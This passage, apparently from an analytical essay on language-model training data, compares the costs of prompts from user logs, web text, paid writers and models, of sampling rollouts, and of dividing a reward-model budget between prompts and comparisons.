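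| Model | $0.0023 | $230 | $17,000 |

Logs cost less than web pages unless the developer pays people to read every prompt. Reading makes logs the more expensive source because the developer rejects a larger share of them and pays for the rejects to be read too. If people read only the 100,000 prompts that pass the automatic checks, reading would add $8,300 for each source and logs would still be cheaper. Running the automatic checks first therefore saves far more than switching between these two sources.

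The share of model-written prompts that pass also affects the ranking. If it fell below about 9%, logs would become cheaper than the model.

The table leaves out licences, legal advice on privacy, and the labour of building and cleaning each dataset. Companies seldom publish these costs, but they could easily determine how the three cheaper sources rank. A month of an engineer's time at $60 an hour costs $9,600, about three times as much as the automated work for all three sources. If privacy review of the logs cost $400 more than licensing the web pages, the logs would become the more expensive of the two.

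Web text is also cheap because developers seldom pay the people who wrote it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers should pay them. Paying the writer of each useful question $1 would add $100,000 to the cost.

Paid writers remain the most expensive source at any realistic wage. At $12 an hour, roughly what the TikTok study paid, a writer would have to finish a prompt in under four seconds to match the cost of web extraction. Paying people makes more sense for prompts that the other sources can't provide.

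Problems with checkable answers cost more because developers often test their difficulty by having a model attempt them. Sancaktar and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem. If each attempt took 5,000 tokens at $0.59 per million, the test would cost about nine cents per candidate. If half the candidates were kept, 100,000 useful model-written problems would cost about $19,000, more than 80 times the figure for open-ended requests. Revising problems repeatedly quadrupled the usable share in their study, which would cut the cost per usable problem by about three quarters if every round costs the same.

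### When rollouts cost more than prompts

The cost of sampling responses to a prompt depends on how many the policy generates and how long they are. The table uses Chang and colleagues' settings for Rufus-Air and assumes that every response reaches its length limit. Rufus-Air has no listed price, so the table uses the July 2026 rate for a 32-billion-parameter model, $0.59 per million tokens.

| Stage | Responses per prompt | Token limit per response | Highest sampling cost per prompt |
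|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (RLHF) | 5 | 30,000 | $0.09 |
| Instruction following | 16 | 16,000 | $0.15 |
| Reasoning | 16 | 30,000 | $0.28 |
| Coding agent | 32 | 60,000 | $1.13 |
| Search agent | 16 | 128,000 | $1.21 |
| General agent | 64 | 32,000 | $1.21 |
| Coding, before the limit was raised | 64 | 64,000 | $2.42 |

Real responses are usually shorter. In the instruction-following stage, their length fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 during training, which lowers the cost to between three and five cents per prompt. The table also leaves out the cost of scoring, tools and model updates. Sampling responses can still easily cost more than obtaining the prompt when it comes from logs, web pages or a model.

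By step 33 of the coding stage, training had drawn about 3,600 problems. At $1 each, those problems would have cost $3,600, while the responses would have cost up to $10,200 at the assumed price. Buying the full pool of 29,405 problems would have cost about $29,400, mostly for problems that the run never used, so it is better to buy expensive prompts in batches as training needs them.

Expert data, by contrast, can cost more than computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume that an expert-made example costs $100. At that price, the roughly 140,000 examples for MiniMax-M1, a 2025 reasoning model, would cost $14 million, compared with $500,000 for computing. The 600 examples for SkyRL-SQL, a database-query model from the same year, would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. The data figures estimate what hiring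 people would cost, not what the developers spent.

Computing cost an average of $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. In runs like these, a prompt that costs a few cents is much cheaper to obtain than to train on, while a $5 prompt from a paid writer costs more than the training.

A prompt wastes its rollouts if they all get the same score. Lu and colleagues found that only about 25% of the 136,000 prompts in their original pool still produced both successes and failures, compared with about 70% of their new multiple-choice tasks. The cost of each group of responses that can teach the policy something is

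(cost of the prompt + cost of its rollouts) / share of prompts with mixed results.

At the reasoning stage's maximum of $0.28 per prompt for rollouts, a useful group from the old pool costs $1.12, assuming the old prompts are free and training uses each prompt once. A useful group from the new tasks would cost $0.40 if they were free too, so the developer could pay about $0.50 for each new task and still break even. The true break-even price is probably lower, since lucky guesses inflate the 70% figure for the new tasks.

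### More prompts or more comparisons?

When training a reward model, a developer has to divide the budget between prompts and labels. Fewer prompts leave more money for comparisons on each one. Survey statisticians face the same choice when they decide how many people to interview in each neighbourhood. Combining the earlier formula for sampling error with a fixed budget gives the best number of comparisons per prompt:

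k = √((prompt cost / label cost) × (within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance)).

Suppose a useful prompt costs $1.60 and a label $0.40, so the cost ratio is 4. If the variance within prompts is also four times the variance between them, the best k is 4. With variances of 4 and 1, a budget of $10,000 has these results:

| Comparisons per prompt | Prompts | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
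| 1 | 5,000 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 0.00064 |
| 9 | 1,923 | 0.00075 |

With paid writers at $5.21 per useful prompt and the same labels, k rises to about 7. With model-written prompts at $0.0023, the formula gives a k of 0.15. Each prompt needs at least one comparison, so the best choice is one comparison on each of as many prompts as possible. That remains the best choice if a model's judgements at about one cent each replace the human labels, because the prompts are still cheaper than the labels.

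Developers rarely know the two variances in advance, but they can estimate them from a small trial with several comparisons per prompt. Overlapping pairs from a single ranking should count as fewer comparisons than the same number of independent pairs.

### When a mixture is worth the trouble

Combining sources means building and checking more than one pipeline. The extra work is worthwhile when one source supplies something that would be hard to find in the other.

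A developer can use user prompts to decide how common each kind of request should be. A random sample of 10,000 would cost about $130 at the log price above. If a subject makes up about 5% of requests, the sample would estimate its share to within roughly 0.4 percentage points 95% of the time. The developer can then generate prompts in similar proportions, though their wording and difficulty may still be unrealistic.

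Logs are an expensive source of rare requests. Suppose one useful prompt in 10,000 comes from a user who gradually reveals a crisis. The 247,830 conversations left after filtering WildChat-4.8M would contain only about 25 such prompts. Finding 1,000 would require ten million useful prompts, which would cost about $130,000 and need a log about 40 times as large. Paid writers could produce 1,000 for about $5,200, and a model could produce them for a few dollars, plus about $80 for a person to read them.

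If such requests made up one prompt in 50, finding 1,000 in the logs would cost about $650, and a separate pipeline would hardly be worth building. If the pipeline takes a month of engineering at $9,600, it becomes cheaper than searching the logs when fewer than about one prompt in 740 is such a request.

Mixing human and synthetic data by budget alone works less well. Banerjee and colleagues note that human examples for helpfulness cost about 130 times as much as synthetic ones, so spending 90% of the money on human data still gives about 14 synthetic examples for each human one. They therefore tried spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data. For summarization with Llama-3.1-8B, every mixture had a win rate of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for the best human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic data. Both sources covered the same task, so the experiment didn't test whether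 one could fill gaps in the other.

The programming experiments by Sancaktar and colleagues are better evidence for mixing. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems helped more on most coding measures than adding 56,000 real ones, so on those measures the synthetic problems would have been the better purchase even at 2.8 times the price of a real problem.
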